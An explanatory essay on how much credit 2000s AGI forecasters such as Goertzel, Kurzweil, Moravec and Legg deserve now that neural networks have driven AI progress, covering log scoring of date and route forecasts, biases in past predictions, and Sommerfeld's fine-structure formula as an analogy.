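# Crediting the AGI forecasts of the 2000s after deep learning

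## What was forecast in the 2000s and what came in the 2020s

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, whereas an ordinary AI program does one thing, such as playing chess or sorting mail. During the 2000s, a small group of researchers and futurists forecast that AGI would exist within a few decades. Most of their colleagues in AI avoided the subject. Several of the years they named fall in or near the 2020s, when AI did advance very fast. That advance came from large neural networks that learn their abilities from data, a method many of the forecasters were not using. Whether the result is AGI is still in dispute. How much credit the forecasters deserve therefore depends on whether their dates were right and, if AGI has arrived, on how much it matters that it came from a different method.

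### What the early AGI researchers meant

According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online compilation of forecasts, Mark Gubrud was probably the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 discussion of automated military production and operations. It spread only in the early 2000s, after Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, needed a title for a collection of papers and his former colleague Shane Legg suggested it. The name was partly a protest against attitudes in the 1990s. Goertzel says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that anyone who talked then about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

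In a talk printed in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) described an AGI system as one that can reflect on itself and can learn and adapt creatively. He disliked the phrase "human-level AI" because he thought it set the goal too low, and he could not see what "human level" would mean for a mind built quite unlike a human one. His objection is reasonable, but his description gives no clear point at which a forecast of AGI has come true, since self-reflection and creative learning come in degrees. Later definitions set a threshold by comparing machines with people. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (Caporal, 2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other.

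The AGI research community was tiny. Goertzel estimated that of 2,000 people at an AI conference, perhaps 50 wanted to talk about human-level general intelligence. He counted that as progress, because five years earlier the mainstream conferences had held no sessions on it. He also predicted that AGI research would have a renaissance within 5 to 15 years, "to be conservative", and that one exciting announcement would be enough to set it off. That window ran from about 2012 to 2022, and the forecast has held up well, since by 2022 some of the richest laboratories in the world were naming AGI as their goal. But it was a forecast of interest in AGI, which is much easier to predict than the arrival of AGI.

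### Builders and trend forecasters

Some members of the group were trying to build AGI. Their usual plan was an integrative cognitive architecture, a system of designed parts (memory, logic, learning, attention) that would together produce general intelligence. Suppose such a system sees a cup fall off a table. A perception module turns the scene into symbols and writes them to a shared memory. An attention mechanism selects entries to process further, a logic module infers that the cup has probably broken, a planner proposes fetching a broom, and a learning module records which inferences were useful. Programmers design each part and also how the parts work together, which is the harder task. Goertzel had such a project, as did Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, who attended the AGI workshop that Goertzel helped to organise in May 2006.

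Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, reached their dates by a different calculation. A hardware-trend forecast starts from an estimate of how many operations per second the brain performs. The forecaster then works out how many a fixed sum of money buys today, and extends the historical growth of computing until the two meet:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain's speed ÷ today's speed)

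If a given sum buys a thousandth of a brain's computing power, and computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the gap closes in ten doublings, or 15 years. If the brain turns out to need ten times more computing power than estimated, the date is only about five years later. This tolerance for error is the method's main attraction. Its weakness is that the formula leaves out software, so the forecaster has to assume that somebody will know how to program the machine at about the time it becomes affordable.

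A builder's forecast date is closer to a project schedule. It depends on a sound design, money and staff, and it can slip indefinitely even as computers get cheaper.

### Neural networks, from 2012 to 2026

A neural network performs a large amount of simple arithmetic in layers. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one replaces negative values with zero). The outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer gives the answer, such as "cat" or the next word of a sentence.

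At first the weights are random and the answers are worthless. Training corrects them. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

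new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

It then repeats this with the next example, many millions of times. No programmer writes down what a cat looks like. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers.

None of it was new in the 2000s, but people later became able to run it at a larger scale, and in 2012 there was evidence that larger scale improved results. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a deep network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. It won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Researchers in speech, translation and game-playing switched to deep networks within a few years.

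Large language models, which are networks trained on a great mass of text to predict the next word, came next. Predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, describes the task as a gateway to general ability for this reason. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, or parameters, in 2020, and ChatGPT brought such models to the public at the end of 2022. The strategy behind them is called scaling, which means improving networks by using more computation, data and weights. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind estimates, according to iXBT's *Что будет после AGI* (2026), that the effective computing power available to AI grew at least tenfold a year over the past decade, counting better algorithms as well as more and faster chips.

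The next two steps were reinforcement learning and agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Laboratories had used this method on games such as Go, and from about 2024 they used it on a large scale to make language models reason through mathematics and code. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It receives a goal, issues a command (run this program, open that page), reads the result and decides on the next command, sometimes for hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) identifies four drivers of recent progress and finds that all have kept working so far: training on text, reinforcement learning, extra computation while the model is answering, and the software around agents.

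### The position in December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human testers, and then measures how long a task models can complete. Its latest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a secondhand report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well on tasks that require judgement. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Reinforcement learning is probably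 part of the reason, because it works best where a program can check the answer, which isn't possible for a research idea.

Figures from real workplaces are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own daily work and none met the standard it sets for employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), takes such numbers as proof that the benchmarks mislead. He has a point about how capable the agents are now, since a working week is more than ten times as long as the tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time.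 But the estimated success rates at least doubled in seven months, so the agents are still improving.

Inc. Russia reported in late November that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, which he produced with the company's Claude model. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines in a language that lets a computer verify each step. It passed a series of independent technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not recognised it. If the proof holds, Claude may have helped to settle one of the most famous questions in mathematics, even though models of its generation cannot yet do an ordinary research job.

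People disagree about whether this record amounts to AGI. After OpenAI released Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that "for me personally" AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) points out that OpenAI made no official declaration. Agüera y Arcas dates the arrival earlier, to the first models with a general command of language. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" there.

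Two veterans of the early AGI community say that current AI falls short of AGI. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading and computation than current models need. Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it does what he could do himself, but faster and without a creative spark.

Forecasts vary as much as verdicts do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect an AI researcher better than the best human teams in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is advancing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can hardly check the estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in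 *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

The latest of these forecasts is a median of 2050, from a panel of experts and practised forecasters. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's strict definition, which requires the machine to beat professionals in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's members also answered in April and May, before Astra. Todd found that practised forecasters had underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months more than AI experts had, so the panel's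 median may well move earlier.

### Dates and routes

"Right decade" is therefore provisional. Several old forecasts were very good if Huang is correct that AGI came in 2026, but more than twenty years early if the panel's date of 2050 is correct.

The premise also needs checking against what each person said. The table lists four forecasters from the earlier period and, for contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She based her forecast on deep learning from the start. Her date is for "transformative AI", AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

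| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date | Expected route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben Goertzel | 2006 | About 2016, given enough money and effort | Integrative cognitive architecture |
| Hans Moravec | 1988; revised 1998 | 2010; later, cheap enough hardware in the 2020s | Robots whose programs improve as computers get faster |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 and 2005 | 2029 | Faster hardware, with software modelled on the brain |
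| Shane Legg | 2009 | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 | More computation plus better learning algorithms |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | Median about 2050 | Training very large neural networks |

Goertzel's date, the only builder's schedule in the table, passed before the 2020s without AGI, as did Moravec's first. The dates in or near the 2020s come from people who were tracking the growth of computing. Moravec's later date, however, is for affordable hardware; he put robots with fully human reasoning at around 2040. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists 2023 beside Kurzweil's name, but that was the year he expected a thousand dollars to buy the computing power of one brain. His date for the machine itself is 2029, which has not yet come.

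Such dates were not rare among believers in AGI. According to the same timeline, nearly half of 60 respondents at the AGI-11 conference in 2011 expected AGI before 2030, while participants in another survey that year gave a median date of 2050.

A forecast can be right or wrong about the date of AGI and, separately, about the route to it. Legg is the best candidate for being right about both. Kurzweil and Moravec may have been right or nearly right about the date but wrong, or only partly right, about the route. How much credit they deserve depends on whether the price of computing was a sound reason for the date, whatever the software turned out to be. If AGI is here or a few years off, Cotra was right about the route, but her date was decades too late. Goertzel's 2006 forecast looks wrong about both, but it is hard to call it simply false because he made it conditional on funding that never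 came.

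## How to score a date

Two people may both expect AGI in the 2020s, one of them almost certain and the other only slightly preferring that decade to the next. If AGI arrives on time, the first deserves more credit, and if it doesn't, she deserves more blame. The log score measures how much more. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened:

score = ln(probability of the actual outcome)

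A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 100% scores ln 1 = 0, the best possible result. Lower probabilities give negative scores, such as −0.69 for 50% and −2.30 for 10%.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so that 60% would get 0.60, would be simpler but would reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in the 2020s and announces a probability q. Her expected score is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2q. This rises with q, so her best move is to announce 100%.

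If she announces a probability q, her expected log score is 0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q). Its slope, 0.6/q − 0.4/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.6, her real belief, so her expected score is highest there. If she announces 60%, she expects −0.67. If she announces 90%, she expects −0.98, and if she announces 100%, she expects minus infinity, because she thinks there is a 40% chance she is wrong. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster's expected score is highest only when she announces her real belief. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) has a proof that the log score is strictly proper for any yes-or-no event.

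Other rules are strictly proper too, but they can give odd results for dates. Two forecasters might each give the 2020s 40%, with one spreading the remaining 60% evenly over six later decades and the other putting it all on the 2050s. If AGI arrives in the 2020s, both get a log score of −0.92. The quadratic score, a common alternative, doubles the probability of the actual outcome and subtracts the squares of all the probabilities. It gives the first forecaster 0.58 and the second 0.28, solely because they distributed the remaining 60% differently. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the actual outcome, apart from rescaled versions of itself. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including it for this reason, among others.

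The log score heavily penalizes forecasters who rule out something that then happens. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions an old criticism that the score has no lower limit and reacts strongly to small changes in a forecast. Moving from 1% to 0.1% lowers the score as much as moving from 100% to 10%. Many academics in the 2000s said that human-level AI would never come, which taken literally is a probability of zero and would score minus infinity on the day AGI arrived. Most of them probably meant something like "very unlikely". Reading "never" as 1% gives −4.61, which is still a very bad score but can be compared with others.

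### When the event has not happened

A forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster in 2006 gave a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, and another gave a 90% chance by the same date. If AGI has not arrived, the first scores ln 0.70 = −0.36 and the second scores ln 0.10 = −2.30. Since people dispute whether AGI is already here, each forecaster also has a second score for the case that it is. The first then scores −1.20 and the second −0.11.

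These early scores remain part of the final scores. Suppose the first forecaster gave 35% to the years 2027 to 2036 and 35% to "later or never". If AGI arrives in 2030, his final score is ln 0.35 = −1.05. That is the −0.36 he already had, plus −0.69 for putting half of his remaining probability on the right decade.

The early ranking favours pessimists, however. Someone who says "never" has a perfect score of zero every year until AGI arrives. A good score in 2026 for doubting AGI is therefore weak evidence of skill, unless the doubter also said when they would stop doubting it.

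### Years without probabilities

Most of the old forecasts are harder to score because the forecaster named only a year. If "2029" means certainty about that year, a miss by one month scores minus infinity, which is absurd. If it means the median, the forecaster gave a 50% chance to AGI by the end of 2029 and scores −0.69 whether it comes by then or not. He could do better or worse than a coin toss only if he also said how his probability was spread around the median. Someone writing in 2005 with a median of 2029 could have given AGI a 45% or a 15% chance of arriving in the 2020s, and if it arrives in that decade, those two forecasts differ by 1.10 in log score.

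Researchers have tried to reconstruct what such people meant. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, turned each forecast into a single median date, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, instead recorded the last year in which a person seemed to think human-level AI less likely than not, and the first in which the person seemed to think it more likely than not. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another who says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint method may put them 50 years apart. AI Impacts' method, however, records a remark that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as a forecast of 3000. On AI Impacts' edited data, the midpoint method gives a median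 date of 2030, and the other method gives 2033 or 2037. The choice of method therefore shifts the median by several years, which is a lot when the question is whether somebody picked the right decade.

### Conditional forecasts

"With enough money, AGI by 2016" is a forecast only for the case where the money arrives. If it doesn't arrive, the forecast is void, like a bet on a cancelled race. Counting it as false would also give the forecaster a reason to misstate his view. Suppose a researcher thinks his project has a 20% chance of funding and, if funded, an 80% chance of success. If the scorer ignores the unfunded cases, the researcher does best by announcing 80%. If the scorer counts them as failures, the researcher does best by announcing 16% (0.2 × 0.8), the chance that the project is both funded and successful, even though he believes it would have an 80% chance if funded.

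Ben Goertzel's 2006 date is void, and earns no credit, as long as his funding condition counts as unmet. The link it assumes between funding and progress can still be implausible. Goertzel helped to survey 21 attendees of the AGI-09 conference in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that most of them did not think a massive increase in funding would have a big payoff, and several feared it would slow the field down. Many thought that progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people, and forecasters cannot predict when those will happen.

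The panel median of 2050 mentioned earlier is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives that agreement an 80% chance. If 2100 comes without it, the 2050 date is not scored, and an expert who gave 80% scores ln 0.20 = −1.61 on the agreement question alone. The experts also give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on the same condition, and multiplying by 80% gives an unconditional chance of roughly 20%.

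### Date and route together

The same arithmetic can handle a forecaster who was right about when AGI would come but wrong about how. Suppose scaled neural networks produce AGI in the 2020s. Forecaster A gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving in that decade and, if it did, a 10% chance of coming from scaled neural networks. Forecaster B gave it a 25% chance of arriving in that decade and, if it did, a 60% chance of coming from scaled neural networks.

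| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the 2020s | 60% | 25% |
| Probability of scaled networks, if in the 2020s | 10% | 60% |
| Probability of both | 6% | 15% |
| Date score | −0.51 | −1.39 |
| Route score | −2.30 | −0.51 |
| Joint score | −2.81 | −1.90 |

On the date alone A wins. On date and route together B wins, because he gave 15% to what happened and she gave it 6%. The joint score is always the sum of the other two, since the probability of both is a product and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

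ln(0.60 × 0.10) = ln 0.60 + ln 0.10

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) uses this property to add up scores over independent events. The events don't need to be independent here, because the second probability is conditional on AGI coming in the 2020s.

A's partial credit is therefore her 0.88 lead on the date, which she keeps in full. B leads by 1.79 on the route and so wins overall. A would have tied B if she had given scaled networks 25% instead of 10%. If the 2020s end without AGI, only the date forecasts count, and B wins again, with ln 0.75 = −0.29 against A's ln 0.40 = −0.92.

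The formula leaves the scorer to decide how finely to divide the routes. Many people in 2005 might have given a fair probability to "neural networks of some kind", but almost nobody would have given any to "networks that predict the next word, then practise on mathematics and code". Narrower descriptions lower everyone's score, so a scorer who chooses the description after seeing the result can make any forecaster look foolish. The fair procedure is to fix a few broad routes that people at the time recognised and use the same list for everyone.

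Real forecasters rarely gave probabilities for routes, and the surveys are only a rough substitute. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that a majority of the AGI-09 attendees favoured an integrative approach over any single technique, so on the route they look more like A than B. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked a wider group in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most. Integrated cognitive architectures got 42.0% and artificial neural networks 39.6%. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, so these figures are not probabilities and can't be used in a log score. But they suggest that neural networks were a respectable answer by then.

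### How lucky a hit could be

Armstrong and Sotala's study gives the best-known reason to suspect that a correct date means little. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They had expected the predictions to be poor, because experts tend to do badly at tasks without feedback, and hardly anyone who predicts AGI finds out soon whether the prediction was good.

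Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about predicted dates for AI. The first was that people predict AI for about the end of their own lives, so that it can save them from death. Only 12 of 55 usable predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so this theory did badly. The second was that people always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is close enough to make the work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong soon. This theory got some support. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing.

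Katja Grace of AI Impacts found a problem with that conclusion when she looked for the column that divided people into experts and non-experts and could not find one. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction. "Expert authority" there meant roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, as Goertzel was. Kurzweil and Moravec were in both groups, so the study partly compared people with themselves. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

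The finding that people tend to name dates about twenty years ahead held up better, though in a weaker form. Armstrong recounted the edited data for Grace, using four groups and a window of 10 to 25 years. The share of predictions inside the window was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The overall share was 36%, the same as in the original study, but the new window is about 50% wider, so the predictions are less bunched than they first appeared. The groups are also very small. AI Impacts counts 13 AGI researchers, so the 54% is probably seven people.

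The same reanalysis cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, summaries of surveys, entries that were not about general AI, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and some entries collected in a biased way. The predicted dates were a similar number of years ahead in predictions made before and after 2000, as the habit would imply. But this is weak support, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

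In a 1972 survey, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists how long human-level AI would take. Their median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, takes this as evidence that researchers did not simply say "twenty years" every year. If AGI has arrived, or arrives soon, that median will have been more accurate than most later forecasts, despite being made fifty years ahead. It would be a mistake to credit this to foresight, because the survey seems to have offered only five options, and the next one above twenty years was fifty.

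### What a hit adds

Someone in 2005 who followed the habit of predicting AGI 15 to 25 years ahead would have named a year from 2020 to 2030 without knowing anything about AI. The score for a correct date is therefore the chance that a forecaster with real insight would name the right period, divided by the chance that someone following the habit would. A correct date should multiply the odds that the forecaster had insight by this ratio.

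Take 36% for the habit, and suppose, generously, that insight guarantees a hit. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8. If a reader thought beforehand that a forecaster had a 10% chance of possessing real insight, a hit raises that to about 24%. If the habit is as strong as 54%, the figure for AGI researchers, the ratio falls to 1.9 and the 10% rises only to 17%. (The 54% covers a wider window, so this is the least that a hit could be worth.)

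The log score gives a similar result. The baseline is a person who gives the period 36% because that is how often people name it. Forecaster A, who gave it 60%, beats the baseline by ln(0.60 ÷ 0.36) = 0.51. Forecaster B, who gave it 25%, scores worse than the baseline on the date alone.

How we found the successful forecaster also matters. If five people each follow the habit independently, the chance that at least one names the right period is 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89%. Anyone who searches old forecasts for a correct one is therefore likely to find it.

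### Did most experts name later dates?

One could reply that only a small group of enthusiasts had this habit, and that it took some insight to disagree with the majority of experts in the 2000s, who named much later dates or none at all. Polls from the time, listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), allow a rough test of this argument.

| Poll | Respondents | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
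| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on technology | Machines equivalent to the human brain | Median 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Attendees of an AI conference | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | Median more than 50 years |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people reached online by a futurist | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | Median 2030 to 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 attendees of an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040 |

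The AI@50 poll, taken at Dartmouth College, is the strongest evidence for the reply. Müller and Bostrom print the full results, in which 50 of the 123 answers were "more than 50 years" and another 50 were "never". Only three people, or 2%, chose 11 to 25 years, the option that covers the 2020s. With that share as the baseline, a correct forecast multiplies the odds that the forecaster had insight by about 41, which would raise a 10% probability to 82%.

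That figure is too good to rely on. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two objections: many of the respondents were probably students, and some may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness. Another question at the same conference supports the second objection. When the organisers asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, about a quarter of the answers were within 25 years, and only 14% were "never". So the phrase "every aspect of human intelligence" probably made many respondents seem more sceptical than they were. The Bainbridge poll's weakness is that few of its respondents worked in AI.

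Public statements show the same pattern as the polls, but less strongly. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date in statements made since 2000 is 2051 for AI researchers outside the AGI community, 2033 for AGI researchers and 2031 for futurists. People who don't expect AGI soon have less reason to make a public statement, so experts who made none presumably expected even later dates. AI Impacts compared statements with surveys of similar people and estimates that this bias makes the median stated date less than a decade earlier than it would otherwise be.

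The reply is therefore right about mainstream AI researchers, but much less so about the AGI researchers whose forecasts are in question, because early dates were ordinary among them. A straight line between the AGI-09 medians of 2020 and 2040 gives about a 20% chance of AGI in the 2020s, and the AGI-11 respondents mentioned earlier were at least as optimistic. If AGI does come by about 2030, the AGI community as a whole will deserve credit for forecasting better than the mainstream, but a single member will deserve much less, because he could have taken his date from others in the community.

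The community should also get less credit for a correct date, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Such a group will be optimistic in any decade, and if it keeps predicting AGI a couple of decades away, it will eventually be right. The median AGI date predicted by AI researchers before 2000 was 1988, though AI Impacts warns that this early sample is noisy.

One way to tell a calculated date from a habitual one is to check whether it moves as time passes. Someone who habitually predicts AGI in about 20 years says 2020 in 2000 and 2030 in 2010. Kurzweil named 2029 in 1999, when it was 30 years away and outside the usual window, and he kept to it in 2005, when it was 24 years away. Habit therefore explains his date poorly, though luck could still explain it. Legg's most likely year, 2025, was 16 years away when he named it, well within the usual window, but he gave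 a full probability distribution, which makes it possible to score his forecast properly.

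## How to judge a route that failed

A forecaster who names the right decade for AGI but the wrong route reaches a correct conclusion by a partly false argument. Philosophers of science have long studied cases like this, because many old theories gave correct predictions from premises scientists later dropped. Many of them consider Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 account of the light hydrogen emits the hardest case.

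### A correct formula from orbits that do not exist

Hydrogen emits light only at certain frequencies, which appear as separate lines in its spectrum. Niels Bohr explained these lines in 1913 by supposing that the atom's single electron can circle the nucleus only in orbits with certain energies. When the electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom emits light with a frequency equal to the lost energy divided by Planck's constant, h. Under a good spectroscope, however, some of the lines split into several very close together. Michelson and Morley had noticed this "fine structure" in 1887, and Bohr's theory did not account for it.

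Sommerfeld allowed elliptical orbits as well as circular ones, but only ellipses of certain shapes. One whole number, n, set an orbit's length, and another, k, set how elongated it was. He then applied special relativity. An electron on an ellipse moves faster near the nucleus, and in his theory its mass rises with its speed, so the ellipse slowly rotates and the orbit's energy shifts slightly. Orbits that had equal energies in Bohr's theory therefore have slightly different energies in Sommerfeld's, which splits the spectral lines.

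In words, the energy of an orbit is Bohr's value multiplied by one plus a small relativistic correction:

E = −(RhcZ² ÷ n²) × [1 + (α²Z² ÷ n²)(n ÷ k − 3/4) + …]

Here R is the Rydberg constant, which sets the scale of the spectrum, c is the speed of light, Z is the charge of the nucleus (1 for hydrogen), α is about 1/137, and the dots stand for negligible terms. If n is 2, k can be 1 or 2, and the two energies differ by about 13 parts in a million. The exact formula also counts the energy of the electron's mass, m₀, and writes n_φ for k and n_r for n − k:

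E = m₀c² × [1 + α²Z² ÷ (n_r + √(n_φ² − α²Z²))²]^(−1/2)

Friedrich Paschen measured the lines in 1916 and told Sommerfeld that they agreed "everywhere most beautifully" with his predictions. Einstein called the theory a revelation, and Max Planck compared it with the discovery of Neptune, as Vickers recounts in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* (2012).

But in modern quantum mechanics the electron follows no definite path, so Sommerfeld's orbits do not exist. Physicists attribute the fine structure to the electron's spin, a built-in angular momentum that Sommerfeld's electron lacked. In 1928 Paul Dirac published an equation that combined quantum mechanics with relativity. C. G. Darwin and W. Gordon solved it exactly for hydrogen the same year, and according to S. K. Suslov their answer was precisely Sommerfeld's formula.

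### Luck, cancelling errors or shared structure

Most physicists who have commented on the match put it down to luck. Ralph Kronig, quoted in BSPS's *Sommerfeld’s Miracle*, called it in 1960 "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". Sommerfeld had left out both the electron's wave behaviour and its spin, and Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam thought that these two errors happened to cancel for hydrogen. If so, he deserves little credit for the match.

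Biedenharn (1983) rejected this explanation in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" revisited and resolved*. He argued that in the simpler theory without relativity, wave mechanics gives the same energies as Bohr's orbits, so leaving out wave mechanics creates no error for the missing spin to cancel. He also found a close parallel between Sommerfeld's derivation and Dirac's. Sommerfeld simplified his problem by using a rotating frame, in which the turning ellipse looks like an ordinary closed one. A matching step in Dirac's theory removes spin from the equation, and this step becomes Sommerfeld's rotation in the limit where quantum effects vanish.

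Vickers at first doubted that this could help. In 2012 he argued that Sommerfeld's success could not come from what he got right, because the modern derivation needs spin and Sommerfeld's theory had no counterpart to it. He reversed this view in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* (Vickers 2018), where he argued that the slow turning of the orbit is the counterpart. Sommerfeld's turning orbit and Dirac's spin both follow from making the theory relativistic, and they affect the angular momentum in the same way.

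Vickers also describes a test for cancelling errors: correct one alone, which should spoil the result if another error was cancelling it. He tries this on the derivation without relativity, where Sommerfeld's rule required certain quantities to be whole multiples of h. A later and better rule adds a half to each whole number. Using the better rule leaves the allowed energies unchanged, so the old rule's error was not cancelling another.

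But the fine structure depends on relativity, and in that case the test gives the opposite result. The physicist Stefan Keppeler added the missing half and got the wrong formula until he also included spin. Vickers replies that Keppeler was using a hybrid of classical and quantum theory in which "spin" means something else, and that nobody can take spin out of Dirac's full theory to see what remains. This is a fair reply, but it means nobody can run the test on the full theory, so cancelling errors remain a possible explanation.

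### Credit for the parts that did the work

Philosophers who defend the link between success and truth usually give credit selectively. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, for example, separate the parts of a theory that were necessary for its successful prediction from the parts that made no difference. Only the necessary parts earn credit, and scientists can check whether they deserved it by seeing whether the successor theory keeps them, at least approximately.

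For example, Bohr predicted the spectrum of ionised helium to five significant figures. His derivation used orbits, but John Norton later rewrote it almost entirely without them. Norton's version needs states with definite energies and light emitted in jumps between those states, and quantum mechanics keeps both. Bohr therefore gets credit for the energy levels and the jumps but not for the orbits. Vickers questions this because Norton's version still uses classical orbits for the states furthest from the nucleus, and because the five-figure accuracy depended on Bohr's assumption that the nucleus wobbles as the electron goes round it.

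Under this strict rule, if a prediction needs five premises and one of them is badly false, the truth of the other four does not explain the success. In his later paper, Vickers relaxes the rule by allowing degrees of credit. He thinks Sommerfeld's success should have raised a physicist's confidence in the orbits a little and in the underlying mathematics a lot. He also gives a premise less credit if a different one would have led to the same prediction.

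Kyle Stanford objects to selective credit because scientists at the time could not have separated the good parts of a theory from the bad. Only people who know the successor theory can do that, so they can always find something that survived. This is an even bigger problem for AGI forecasts, which are much looser than theories in physics. An admirer could defend almost any forecaster of the 2000s by saying that the forecaster knew computers would matter. The best protection is to use only premises the forecaster wrote down before the outcome, and to give most weight to those used in the forecaster's calculations.

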